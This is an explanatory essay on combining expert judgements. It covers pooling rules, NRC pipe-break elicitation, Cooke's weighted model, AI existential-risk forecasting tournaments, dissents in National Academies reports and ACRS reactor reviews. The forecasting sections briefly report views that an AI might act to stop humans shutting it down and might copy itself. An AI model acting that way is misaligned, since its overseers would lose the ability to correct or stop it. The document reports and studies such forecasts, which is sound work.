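| Rule | Chance of failure per year | About once in | Chance per year if the most worried expert says 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0033 | 300 years | 0.033 |
| Geometric mean | 0.000046 | 22,000 years | 0.0001 |
| Median | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.00001 |

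If the regulator accepts a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 a year, the weld is unacceptable under the arithmetic mean but acceptable under the other two rules.

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the three experts is right and the panel has no idea which. There is then a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. This alone makes the overall chance about 1 in 300, and the two low estimates add very little to it.

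The geometric mean suits a panel whose members are all estimating the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because such errors tend to cancel. But one expert who is very confident that the risk is low can lower the mean greatly. On a panel of three, if the least worried expert says 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in a million, the geometric mean falls 100-fold. If that expert says zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others say.

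The median depends only on the order of the answers, so nobody can move it far by exaggerating. This protects a panel against strategic answers, but it also gives a well-founded warning from one expert no more effect than a mild worry.

The right rule therefore depends on why the experts disagree. If they understood the question differently, the panel should ask it again. If the most worried expert has a different model of how steel ages, and nobody can refute it, the arithmetic mean is a better guide to the danger.

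A panel can avoid some of this argument by calculating the answer under every rule. If they all lead to the same decision, it can publish one number. If they don't, it should publish each expert's answer and reasons, because otherwise readers won't know that the decision depended on the choice of rule. Separate answers are also better when the experts' answers fall into two groups that are far apart.

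### How often reactor pipes break

The NRC faced this problem when it reconsidered its rules on emergency cooling. The rules required a reactor to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in its cooling circuit, which engineers consider extremely unlikely. To base the rules on a smaller break, the NRC needed to know how often breaks of each size would happen, but only breaks of the smallest size had ever occurred.

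The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes how the agency asked twelve experts to estimate how often these accidents would occur. The experts came from industry, research laboratories and the Swedish nuclear regulator, among others. They considered six sizes of break in two types of reactor, after 25, 40 and 60 years of operation.

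People find it hard to judge whether something happens once in a million years or once in ten million, so the organisers mostly asked for comparisons. A few panellists first estimated how often pipes would break under well-defined conditions, using operating records or models of how cracks grow. Each panellist then chose one of these base cases and judged how many times more or less often other parts would fail. For each ratio, they gave a median, 5th and 95th percentiles, and their reasons.

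The panel also had to judge how accurate the base cases were and whether safety culture at the plants would change. Each expert had a day-long interview and could revise their answers afterwards.

The experts largely agreed about the engineering. Most thought, for example, that a small pipe was more likely to break completely than a large pipe was to develop a hole of the same size. But their numbers differed widely, especially for the largest breaks. For some of the group's estimates, the top of the confidence interval was as much as 1,000 times the bottom.

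The organisers then tried different corrections for overconfidence and different assumptions about how the experts' answers were related, but the choice of pooling rule affected the results most. Their main estimates used the geometric mean, which was close to the median expert's view. The largest pipe in a pressurised water reactor, the most common type in the United States, would break about once in 34 million years on average by this method.

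The arithmetic mean and a mixture distribution, which averages the experts' whole probability curves instead of single numbers, both gave significantly higher averages and upper limits. In a mixture of twelve experts, each supplies 8.3% of the total probability, so if one expert's entire curve lies above all the others, that expert alone determines the mixture's 95th percentile.

The experts' estimates could be partly checked against operating records. In boiling water reactors, the smallest breaks had occurred about 5.5 times per 10,000 years of operation, and the experts estimated 6.5. For pressurised water reactors, their estimate was twice the historical rate, partly because they expected more trouble from a type of corrosion. These results are encouraging but only weak evidence that the experts were right about the largest pipes, because those estimates extrapolate much further from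 the record.

The NRC did not recommend one set of estimates for every purpose. When its staff chose a break size for a proposed regulation, they considered the results under all the methods. This was sensible, but it leaves more work for whoever uses the estimates, and an analyst who wants a particular answer can pick the pooling rule that gives it. A regulator could prevent this by choosing its pooling rule before it sees the experts' numbers.

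### Giving better experts more weight

These rules treat every expert alike. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The researchers who surveyed ice-sheet experts for sea-level projections used this model.

The test consists of seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the organisers know but the experts don't. The reactor committee's experts might estimate how much a crack deepened at another plant, where engineers have measured it but not yet published the result. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below them.

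The model then calculates two scores, for which Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the technical details. The calibration score shows how well the expert's probabilities match the answers. The three values divide the possible answers into four groups, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If p stands for these expected shares, s for the actual shares and N for the number of seed questions, then

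calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p))

The sum is zero when the actual shares match the expected ones, and it grows as they move apart. The symbol χ² stands for a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how large the right-hand side would be by chance alone. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is therefore the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

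An expert could be well calibrated but useless by giving enormous ranges, so the information score is higher for narrow ones. The analyst sets a plausible range for each question, a little wider than the spread of all the experts' answers, and works out what share r of it lies in each of the four groups. Then

information = Σ p ln(p ÷ r), averaged over the questions

weight ∝ calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff

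The analyst finally averages the experts' probability curves using these weights.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each with a plausible range from 0 to 100. On every question, the cautious expert gives 20, 50 and 80 as the low, middle and high values, and the bold expert gives 45, 50 and 55. The true value is below 20 once, between 20 and 45 twice, between 45 and 50 twice, between 50 and 55 twice, and between 55 and 80 three times.

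| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| Truths outside the expert's range | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Information | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Share of the weight, with no cutoff | 98% | 2% |

The bold expert's answers are nearly eight times as informative by this measure, but calibration varies much more, so it largely determines the result. With a typical cutoff of 0.05, the bold expert would get no weight.

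### Whether the weights improve the answer

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies that used the model between 2006 and March 2015. On the seed questions, the weighted combination did better than equal weights in all but one study. This comparison favors the weighted combination because the same questions had determined the weights, so any experts who did well on them by luck also got more weight.

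A fairer test, called cross-validation, sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the result on the others. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen argued that the model's advantage was much less clear on questions that had not been used to set the weights. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes such tests, which several other researchers then ran on a public database of earlier studies.

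Colson and Cooke set the experts' weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the remaining 20%. They scored each combination by multiplying its calibration by its information, and the weighted combination scored higher than the unweighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. If the weights made no difference, a result at least this good would occur about once in 1,500 tries.

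However, the gain came from narrower ranges. On the new questions, the weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. A company choosing between investments may accept that tradeoff, but a committee that mainly wants to avoid an unexpected bad outcome might reasonably prefer equal weights.

There are other reasons to be cautious about Cooke's model. Cooke invented it and co-wrote the strongest evidence for it, although other researchers can check the data. Luck greatly affects experts' scores when there are only about ten seed questions. Experts given zero weight may refuse to support the report.

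The test is useful even for a panel that weights its experts equally. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these 33 studies were statistically accurate. An organiser who learns early that some experts on a panel are inaccurate can give them more practice or ask them to reconsider their ranges.

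The model also assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will do well on the main question. This is plausible if all the questions are about cracks in steel, but much less certain if the seed questions are about next year's AI models and the main question is whether AI will kill everyone this century.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons. The rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics.

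Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of up to 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts. Catastrophe here means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
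| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good explanations. Some doubted that an AI could reach people in remote places or would have any reason to spend resources on killing them. Others thought an AI might act first to prevent humans from shutting it down. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

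Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they can't be embarrassed by being proved wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimates do suggest a bias. But people would also make extreme forecasts only for the distant future if they honestly thought that today's AI is fairly safe and that much more capable AI won't be.

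The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant dates it scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. People with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

That is weak evidence for the lower number, because the top fifth of the experts was only five people. The superforecasters also got their higher scores by predicting each other's forecasts, and were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. They are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts, so they may simply know each other's views.

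### Why sceptics and worried experts still disagree

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

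The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start of the project to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments in the project hadn't caused the changes in their estimates.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Both groups also gave a chance of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

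The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried experts started from the fact that humans often wiped out a continent's large animals after arriving there. In the terms of the reactor example, the groups trusted different models, so more data of the usual kind would not quickly reduce their disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

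The study can't show how common either view is, because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed. But its final estimates help show why such forecasts are so hard to score directly. Nobody would be left to score them if humanity died out, and ten years without a catastrophe would provide little evidence for either side. If a 20% risk by 2100 is spread evenly over about 75 years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in the next ten is 97%. The sceptics would put that chance at nearly 100%, so ten years without a catastrophe would multiply the odds in their favour by only about 1.03.

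### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, researchers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had badly underestimated AI. The experts had given an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%, to the progress that AI made on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance.

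Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple formulas that assumed either no change or a continuation of the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is good evidence for pooling forecasts on ordinary questions.

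The institute also checked whether people who did well on the short-term questions had different views about long-term risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero.

### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

The institute has since set up a larger, regular survey of AI researchers, economists, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In 2025 the experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year, and cites this as an example of forecasters underestimating AI.

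One surprise doesn't prove that a 5% forecast was bad, since about one in twenty events given that probability should happen. But the forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In April 2026, panel members predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

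The same survey showed that views had moved somewhat. On a scale of technological importance with a maximum of 10, the experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

Forecasters do much better in most other fields. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that across about a million questions, collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI systems are now good at short-term questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several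 models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. These models could make it much cheaper to pool forecasts on near-term questions, but they also have few past catastrophes to learn from.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's estimates.

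| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2022, because the institute recruited different experts and the new estimates depend on a scenario. But asking about scenarios is an improvement, because it separates disagreement about how quickly AI will advance, which new evidence can settle within a few years, from disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

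Even specialists find precise wording hard. A question in one of the panel's early surveys asked people to predict what other panellists would later say, but the Forecasting Research Institute's report presented the answers as probabilities of the events themselves. Readers noticed, and the institute corrected the report, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### What a good short-term record shows

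A good forecasting record on near-term questions is evidence that someone follows the field, avoids overconfidence and has a reasonable idea of how fast AI is advancing. It is much weaker evidence that they understand how an AI far more capable than today's would behave, because nobody has observed one.

Short-term results can still affect a long-term forecast if the forecaster has explained how the two are connected. After the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who has since become convinced that such AI is coming soon therefore has good reason to raise their estimate. Even with that assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', compared with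 about nine times without it.

A panel on AI risk should therefore score its members on near-term questions, preferably ones whose answers they have agreed in advance would change their minds. It shouldn't use those scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. It should publish the sceptical and worried groups' estimates of that risk separately, with the reasons for each. The arithmetic mean of the two groups' estimates, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 1.5%, but neither group believes either figure.

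## Printing minority statements in National Academies reports

Publishing separate estimates can satisfy both sides of a panel, but sometimes a member still can't accept the report. The National Academies let that member include a signed dissent, or minority statement, in the report. Members have done this in reports on radiation, scientific misconduct, nuclear waste and car safety, and some of their statements were much more useful to readers than others.

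### What a member who disagrees can do

Suppose a metallurgist on the committee studying the ageing reactor can't accept the draft's conclusion that the weld will hold. Her obvious first step is to argue against it. She has some bargaining power because, under the National Academies' review guidelines, a draft goes to reviewers only after all its authors are satisfied with it, and the Academies release the revised draft only after all the authors approve it.

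A committee member who can't persuade the others can ask the committee to state in the report that its members disagreed. This works well for a narrow disagreement. The Academies' *Veterans and Agent Orange* reports sort diseases by how strongly the evidence links them to herbicides that the US military used in Vietnam. The committee for the 2006 update could not agree whether the evidence on ischaemic heart disease was "limited or suggestive" or "inadequate", and told readers so. The next committee chose "limited or suggestive", and the US government then made it easier for Vietnam veterans with the disease to get compensation.

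A committee member who thinks the report's main conclusion is wrong can write a minority statement. She can also resign, which takes her name off the report, but then readers don't learn what she thought was wrong with it. The Academies keep drafts confidential even after they publish a report, so she couldn't easily explain which passage made her leave. The committee would also lose its best critic of the draft.

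### Reviewers check the report but not the dissent

The Academies' anonymous reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a draft's conclusions, not whether they would have reached the same ones. One or two other experts then decide whether the committee has responded adequately to the reviewers' comments.

When the report comes out, the Academies publish the reviewers' names but not their comments, and the reviewers are not supposed to reveal what they wrote or what the committee changed. According to the guidelines, this encourages reviewers to speak freely. A young researcher may well be franker about a famous chairman's chapter if nobody will connect her with the criticism. But outsiders can't find out whether a reviewer raised a serious objection, whereas they can with the IPCC, which publishes its review comments. A printed dissent may therefore be the only public sign that anyone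 objected.

According to a notice in the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), dissenting statements did not go through the Academies' normal review, and neither the committee nor the staff could edit them. The Research Council, which runs the Academies' studies, neither endorsed them nor took responsibility for them. The Academies' current guidelines for reviewers don't mention dissents.

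This rule stops the majority from weakening a dissent, but it also means that nobody has to correct a dissenter's mistakes.

### Estimating the cancer risk from low doses of radiation

The 1980 radiation report is usually called BEIR III, after the Committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiations. In 1976 the EPA had asked the committee to update a 1972 report. The hardest part was estimating how many cancers low doses of X-rays and gamma rays cause.

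Most of the evidence came from much higher doses, such as those received by radiotherapy patients and atomic bomb survivors. The report gives doses in rads, an older unit. Natural background radiation gives a person about a tenth of a rad a year, while much of the useful data came from people who had received 100 rads or more.

Researchers can't easily study low doses directly, because the number of people they need grows with the inverse square of the effect. If they need 1,000 exposed people and 1,000 unexposed people to detect extra cancers at 100 rads, they need about 100,000 in each group at 10 rads and 10 million in each group at 1 rad. The committee therefore had to choose a formula to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. It considered three, where D is the dose and a and b are constants:

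linear: extra risk = aD

quadratic: extra risk = bD²

linear-quadratic: extra risk = aD + bD²

The linear model makes sense if a single piece of damage to a cell can start a cancer, because doubling the dose then doubles the harm. The quadratic model makes sense if two separate pieces of damage have to combine, which rarely happens at low doses. The linear-quadratic model allows for both mechanisms.

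Suppose 100 rads causes 100 extra cancers in a large group. At 10 rads, the linear model predicts 10 extra cancers and the quadratic model predicts one. The linear-quadratic model's prediction depends on the dose at which its linear and quadratic terms are equal. One of the committee's calculations put that dose at about 116 rads, which gives about six extra cancers at 10 rads.

The committee also had to guess how many cancers would appear later in life, since many of the people it had data on were still alive. One method assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers each year. The other assumed that it raises a person's normal cancer risk by a fixed proportion, which adds more cancers as people age. The table shows the committee's estimates of the extra cancer deaths if a million people each received a single dose of 10 rads. About 163,800 of them would die of cancer even without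 the radiation.

| Model | Fixed number added each year | Fixed proportion of normal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,671 | 5,014 |
| Linear-quadratic | 766 | 2,255 |
| Quadratic | 95 | 276 |

The highest estimate is about 53 times the lowest. The choice of formula changes the estimate by a factor of about 18, and the method of projecting later cancers changes it by a factor of about three.

For a million people who received 1 rad every year from birth, the linear model gave 11,250 to 30,520 extra deaths and the linear-quadratic model gave 4,751 to 12,920. The committee didn't calculate a quadratic estimate for this case because the risk per rad was so small.

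### The withdrawn draft

An earlier version of the report used the linear model for every cancer except leukaemia. The Academies released it at a press conference in May 1979, but stopped distributing it after learning that many members thought the cancer section ignored some of the committee's views. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, appointed seven members to restate that section.

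The new version appeared in July 1980 and included all three models. The committee preferred the linear-quadratic model and used the linear and quadratic models as upper and lower limits. In a covering letter, Handler told the EPA that it could use the linear estimates if society wanted to be cautious, or the linear-quadratic ones if it wanted scientists' best judgement. He defended the delay as better than giving "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists".

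This was good advice because it separated a scientific question from a question about values. The EPA could be cautious without pretending that most of the committee believed the highest numbers.

Jacob Fabrikant, a radiologist who led the discussions about the new section, described the dispute in two lectures. In *The BEIR-III Report and Its Implications for Radiation Protection* (1980), he said members disagreed about assumptions and interpretation, not the data. In *Controversial Issues Confronting the BEIR III Committee* (1981), he explained that the human data were too weak to show which formula was right. But in animal experiments, each additional rad usually did more harm as the dose rose, up to a point. This favoured a curve over a straight line, and the linear-quadratic model avoided relying on either extreme.

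### Two dissents on opposite sides

Two members refused to endorse the new version. One was the committee's chairman, Edward Radford, an epidemiologist who favoured the linear model. Part of his 28-page statement is about procedure. The subcommittee on cancer had voted for the linear model in October 1977 and never reversed that vote. It last met in December 1978, so its members could comment on the new section only by post, and few did.

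Radford's main scientific objection was that the new version used leukaemia data to set the shape of the curve for all other cancers. "The leukemia tail is still wagging the radiogenic cancer dog", he wrote. He accepted the linear-quadratic model for leukaemia, which often involves a visible rearrangement of chromosomes that requires two breaks. But he saw no good evidence that solid tumours, such as breast cancer, start in the same way.

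He also thought the report should concentrate on cancer cases instead of deaths, because many people survive breast and thyroid cancer. By his calculation, a dose of 10 rads would cause 2,600 to 8,800 extra cases per million men and 5,500 to 16,200 per million women.

Harald Rossi, a radiation physicist, objected that the report still included linear estimates. He expected regulators to choose the highest number out of prudence. Rossi plotted cancer deaths among the bomb survivors and found no detectable increase in Nagasaki below about 300 rads, measured in air. Cancer deaths in Hiroshima rose at much lower doses, which he attributed to neutrons, a more damaging type of radiation that the Nagasaki bomb had hardly produced. He concluded that gamma rays were less dangerous than even the report's lowest estimates implied, and that neutrons were more dangerous than its readers would infer.

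Radford replied in his own dissent that Rossi had not adjusted the graph for age, although the Nagasaki survivors were younger. Rossi had also included the years 1950 to 1954, when radiation was unlikely to have caused any cancers except leukaemia. Rossi assumed that adjusting for age and sex would make little difference. A reviewer could have asked him to test this by redrawing the graph, but under the Academies' rule nobody had to do so.

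Three other members signed comments that questioned some of the calculations but said they were not dissenting. The medical physicist Edward Webster, who wrote the comments, pointed out that the committee had adjusted its fit to the bomb survivors' data. Without this change, the preferred estimates for solid tumours would have been about a third as high. Counting the dissents would therefore understate how much members disagreed.

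### What later radiation reports concluded

The Academies returned to the question in BEIR V in 1990 and BEIR VII in 2006. Both reports used a linear model for solid tumours and a linear-quadratic model for leukaemia, as the withdrawn 1979 draft had. BEIR V estimated that a single dose of 10 rads would cause about 8,000 extra cancer deaths per million people, and BEIR VII estimated roughly 5,700. Both figures are higher than any in the 1980 table.

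Rossi's argument weakened in the 1980s, when physicists recalculated the bombs' radiation and found far fewer neutrons at Hiroshima than they had thought. Neutrons could no longer explain much of the difference between the cities. The 1980 majority was partly right, since BEIR VII divided its solid tumour estimates by 1.5 to allow for a smaller effect per rad at low doses.

On the main question, Radford was closer than the majority to what later committees concluded. His dissent shows why the EPA was better off with the linear estimates and his reasons for them than with only the majority's preferred numbers. It doesn't show that dissenters are usually right, since Rossi dissented too.

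### A definition, an assumption and an estimate

The 1992 report *Responsible Science* tried to distinguish scientific misconduct, which institutions should investigate and punish, from merely questionable practices. Howard Schachman and Keith Yamamoto refused to support the report. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Minority Statement* (1992), they argued that a vague category of "other misconduct" blurred the distinction. They feared that the government might intervene over sloppy work or authorship disputes, which they thought scientists should handle through education and discussion.

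The two dissenters also complained that the report's tone was unfair to scientists and that it paid too little attention to conflicts of interest and to how institutions respond to accusations. Their statement is only a few hundred words long and contains no replacement definition, so readers can't tell exactly which cases they would have treated differently.

In 1995 a committee advised on safety standards for the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. *Biographical Information on Committee Members*, a set of National Research Council appendices, reprints a law that required the EPA's standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings. The committee's choice of method therefore mattered more than it would have in ordinary advice.

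The committee had to decide whose radiation dose the standard should limit. One appendix to its report describes a method that would simulate how people near the site might be exposed to contaminated groundwater, to identify the group most at risk. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer, wanted to assume a subsistence farmer who drinks the contaminated water and grows food with it. According to *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain*, he called this the most cautious approach and pointed out that several countries already used it.

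Suppose the legal limit is 15 units of radiation a year, and the farmer would receive 20 while the people in the simulated group would receive 5. The site would fail the test based on the farmer and pass the one based on the group. The dispute was largely about how cautious to be when nobody knows how people will live thousands of years from now, so measuring the groundwater couldn't settle it.

The 2002 fuel-economy dissent was about how to interpret data. American fuel-economy rules had encouraged manufacturers to make smaller, lighter cars. The majority concluded that the lighter, smaller vehicles of the 1970s and early 1980s had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 additional traffic deaths in 1993, a figure quoted in *Effect of Fuel Economy*. David Greene, a transport researcher, and Maryann Keller, a car industry analyst, disagreed, and the National Academies printed their dissent as an appendix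 to the report.

Greene and Keller accepted that people in the lighter of two colliding cars are in more danger. In a head-on crash, the changes in the cars' speeds depend on the ratio of their masses:

change in speed of car 1 ÷ change in speed of car 2 = mass of car 2 ÷ mass of car 1

The risk of death rises with roughly the fourth power of the change in speed. If one car weighs twice as much as the other, people in the lighter car are therefore about 16 (2 to the power of 4) times as likely to die. But if both cars become 10% lighter, the ratio of their weights stays the same, so this formula predicts no additional deaths.

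They then used the most thorough government study of the subject to calculate what would happen if every car and light truck became 10% lighter. Deaths in collisions with other road users would rise by 16, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Deaths in single-vehicle crashes, such as when a car rolls over or hits a tree, would rise by 830, for a total increase of 846, plus or minus 147.

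Greene and Keller doubted the figure of 830, because lighter cars did as well as heavier ones when testers crashed them into fixed barriers. They suspected that the study had confused the effects of light cars with the effects of their drivers, who tend to be younger. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they acknowledged that crash tests leave out some of what happens on real roads. Their total describes a future change to newer vehicles, so it also can't be compared directly with the majority's estimate.

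### What makes a dissent useful

Greene and Keller's statement is the most useful of these three because readers can see which step they dispute and how much depends on it. Readers can discount the 830 deaths if they trust the barrier tests and keep them otherwise. Pigford's dissent also identifies a precise choice that a regulator could make differently. Schachman and Yamamoto would have helped readers more by listing a few borderline cases and showing how each definition would classify them.

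A dissent is also easier to judge if the majority answers it in the same volume. BEIR III has no point-by-point reply to either dissenter. The closest is Radford's criticism of Rossi's graph, but Radford was a dissenter himself. Fabrikant's 1981 lecture gave some of the majority's reasons, but it came ten months after the report, in a place where few of the report's readers would have looked.

Regulators sometimes take dissents seriously. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript shows that Pigford's statement was on the agenda when the agency's nuclear waste advisers discussed the Yucca Mountain report. A later EPA document included the subsistence farmer among four scenarios for how people might use contaminated water. The EPA eventually chose a rural resident who drinks two litres of local well water a day and otherwise lives like people in the area, a less cautious assumption than Pigford's.

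### Do dissents make reports easier to dismiss?

The main argument against printing dissents is that they help people with an interest in the outcome. A company that dislikes a report can quote the one member who rejected it and claim that the experts disagree. Evidence on how often this happens, and on how often members dissent, is mostly anecdotal, so it's hard to know how much damage dissents do.

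Readers can dismiss the dissenters, as happened in the argument over fuel economy. In *Does CAFE Kill*, a talk published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, Evans called the majority's findings sensible and Greene, one of the dissenters, "an environmental zealot". He also pointed out that only two of the panel's 13 members had been elected to the Academies, and that both supported the majority. None of this shows whether Greene's calculations were right.

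Keeping quiet about a disagreement can also damage a report. In 1979 the Academies released a version of BEIR III that many members thought was one-sided, and then had to withdraw it publicly. Newspapers and scientific journals covered the dispute anyway. Even if the final report had left out the dissents, a nuclear company could have quoted its lowest estimate and an opponent of nuclear power its highest.

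The Academies could make dissents harder to misuse without suppressing them. A report could state how many members hold each view, so that readers don't overestimate support for a dissent. The majority could reply to each dissent. Reviewers could also check dissents for factual errors and publish any corrections beside them, as long as they had no power to remove or rewrite the argument.

Perhaps the best argument for printing dissents is that they let the majority write more clearly. Suppose a committee is reviewing a cracked weld in a reactor. If every member has to accept the same sentence, they may end up with "the crack may be growing". If a metallurgist who disagrees can publish her own view, the others can estimate how fast the crack is growing, and she can explain why she thinks their estimate is too low.

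## Voting on a reactor's safety and appending individual comments

The National Academies release a report only after all its authors approve it, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) decides by majority vote. An outvoted member may append comments to the committee's letter. Majority voting suits a committee that has to judge one reactor after another, because a single member can't hold up a letter by refusing to agree.

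### How the committee reviewed one reactor

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, applied to build a small reactor called the BWRX-300 at Clinch River in Tennessee. The ACRS finished its review on 4 June 2026. The next day, its three officers explained to the NRC's commissioners how such reviews now work, as recorded in the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026).

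The committee used to go through the NRC staff's safety evaluation chapter by chapter, late in the process. It now starts work as soon as the staff accept an application for review. One member with the right expertise lists the features that are "unique, novel, and noteworthy", such as a new fuel or an unusual valve. The other members challenge the list, because a valve that is new to one member may be familiar to five others. The committee then meets the staff briefly in private to check that both groups have noticed the same features.

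The company next explains to a subcommittee how the reactor would control the heat it produces, remove that heat and keep radioactive material inside. Members check that the whole safety case makes sense, but they examine only the new features in depth. The NRC's staff mostly check each chapter of the application against the rules. Clinch River needed only one or two fact-finding meetings because its technology is well understood.

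A subcommittee can't advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on its own. Its members prepare a draft letter, which the full committee edits in public unless the law protects the material. In March 2026 the vice-chairman, Dave Petti, read out a draft and promised to point out the new paragraphs, according to an NRC transcript. He told the commissioners that letter writing was "messy sausage making", but that members reached consensus by talking through the issues as they wrote.

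Trade secrets make this harder. Petti recalled one application in which everything was proprietary. Members had to look at the material on a screen, then write their letter in an open meeting without discussing what they had seen.

ACRS's letter on Clinch River, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026), left some questions for the operating licence, which TVA needs before it can run the plant. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation*, these included tests of whether cooling water would circulate steadily at low power. Some tests need a finished reactor, so the delay is reasonable. But by then TVA will have spent a lot of money on the plant, which will make it harder for the NRC to refuse the licence.

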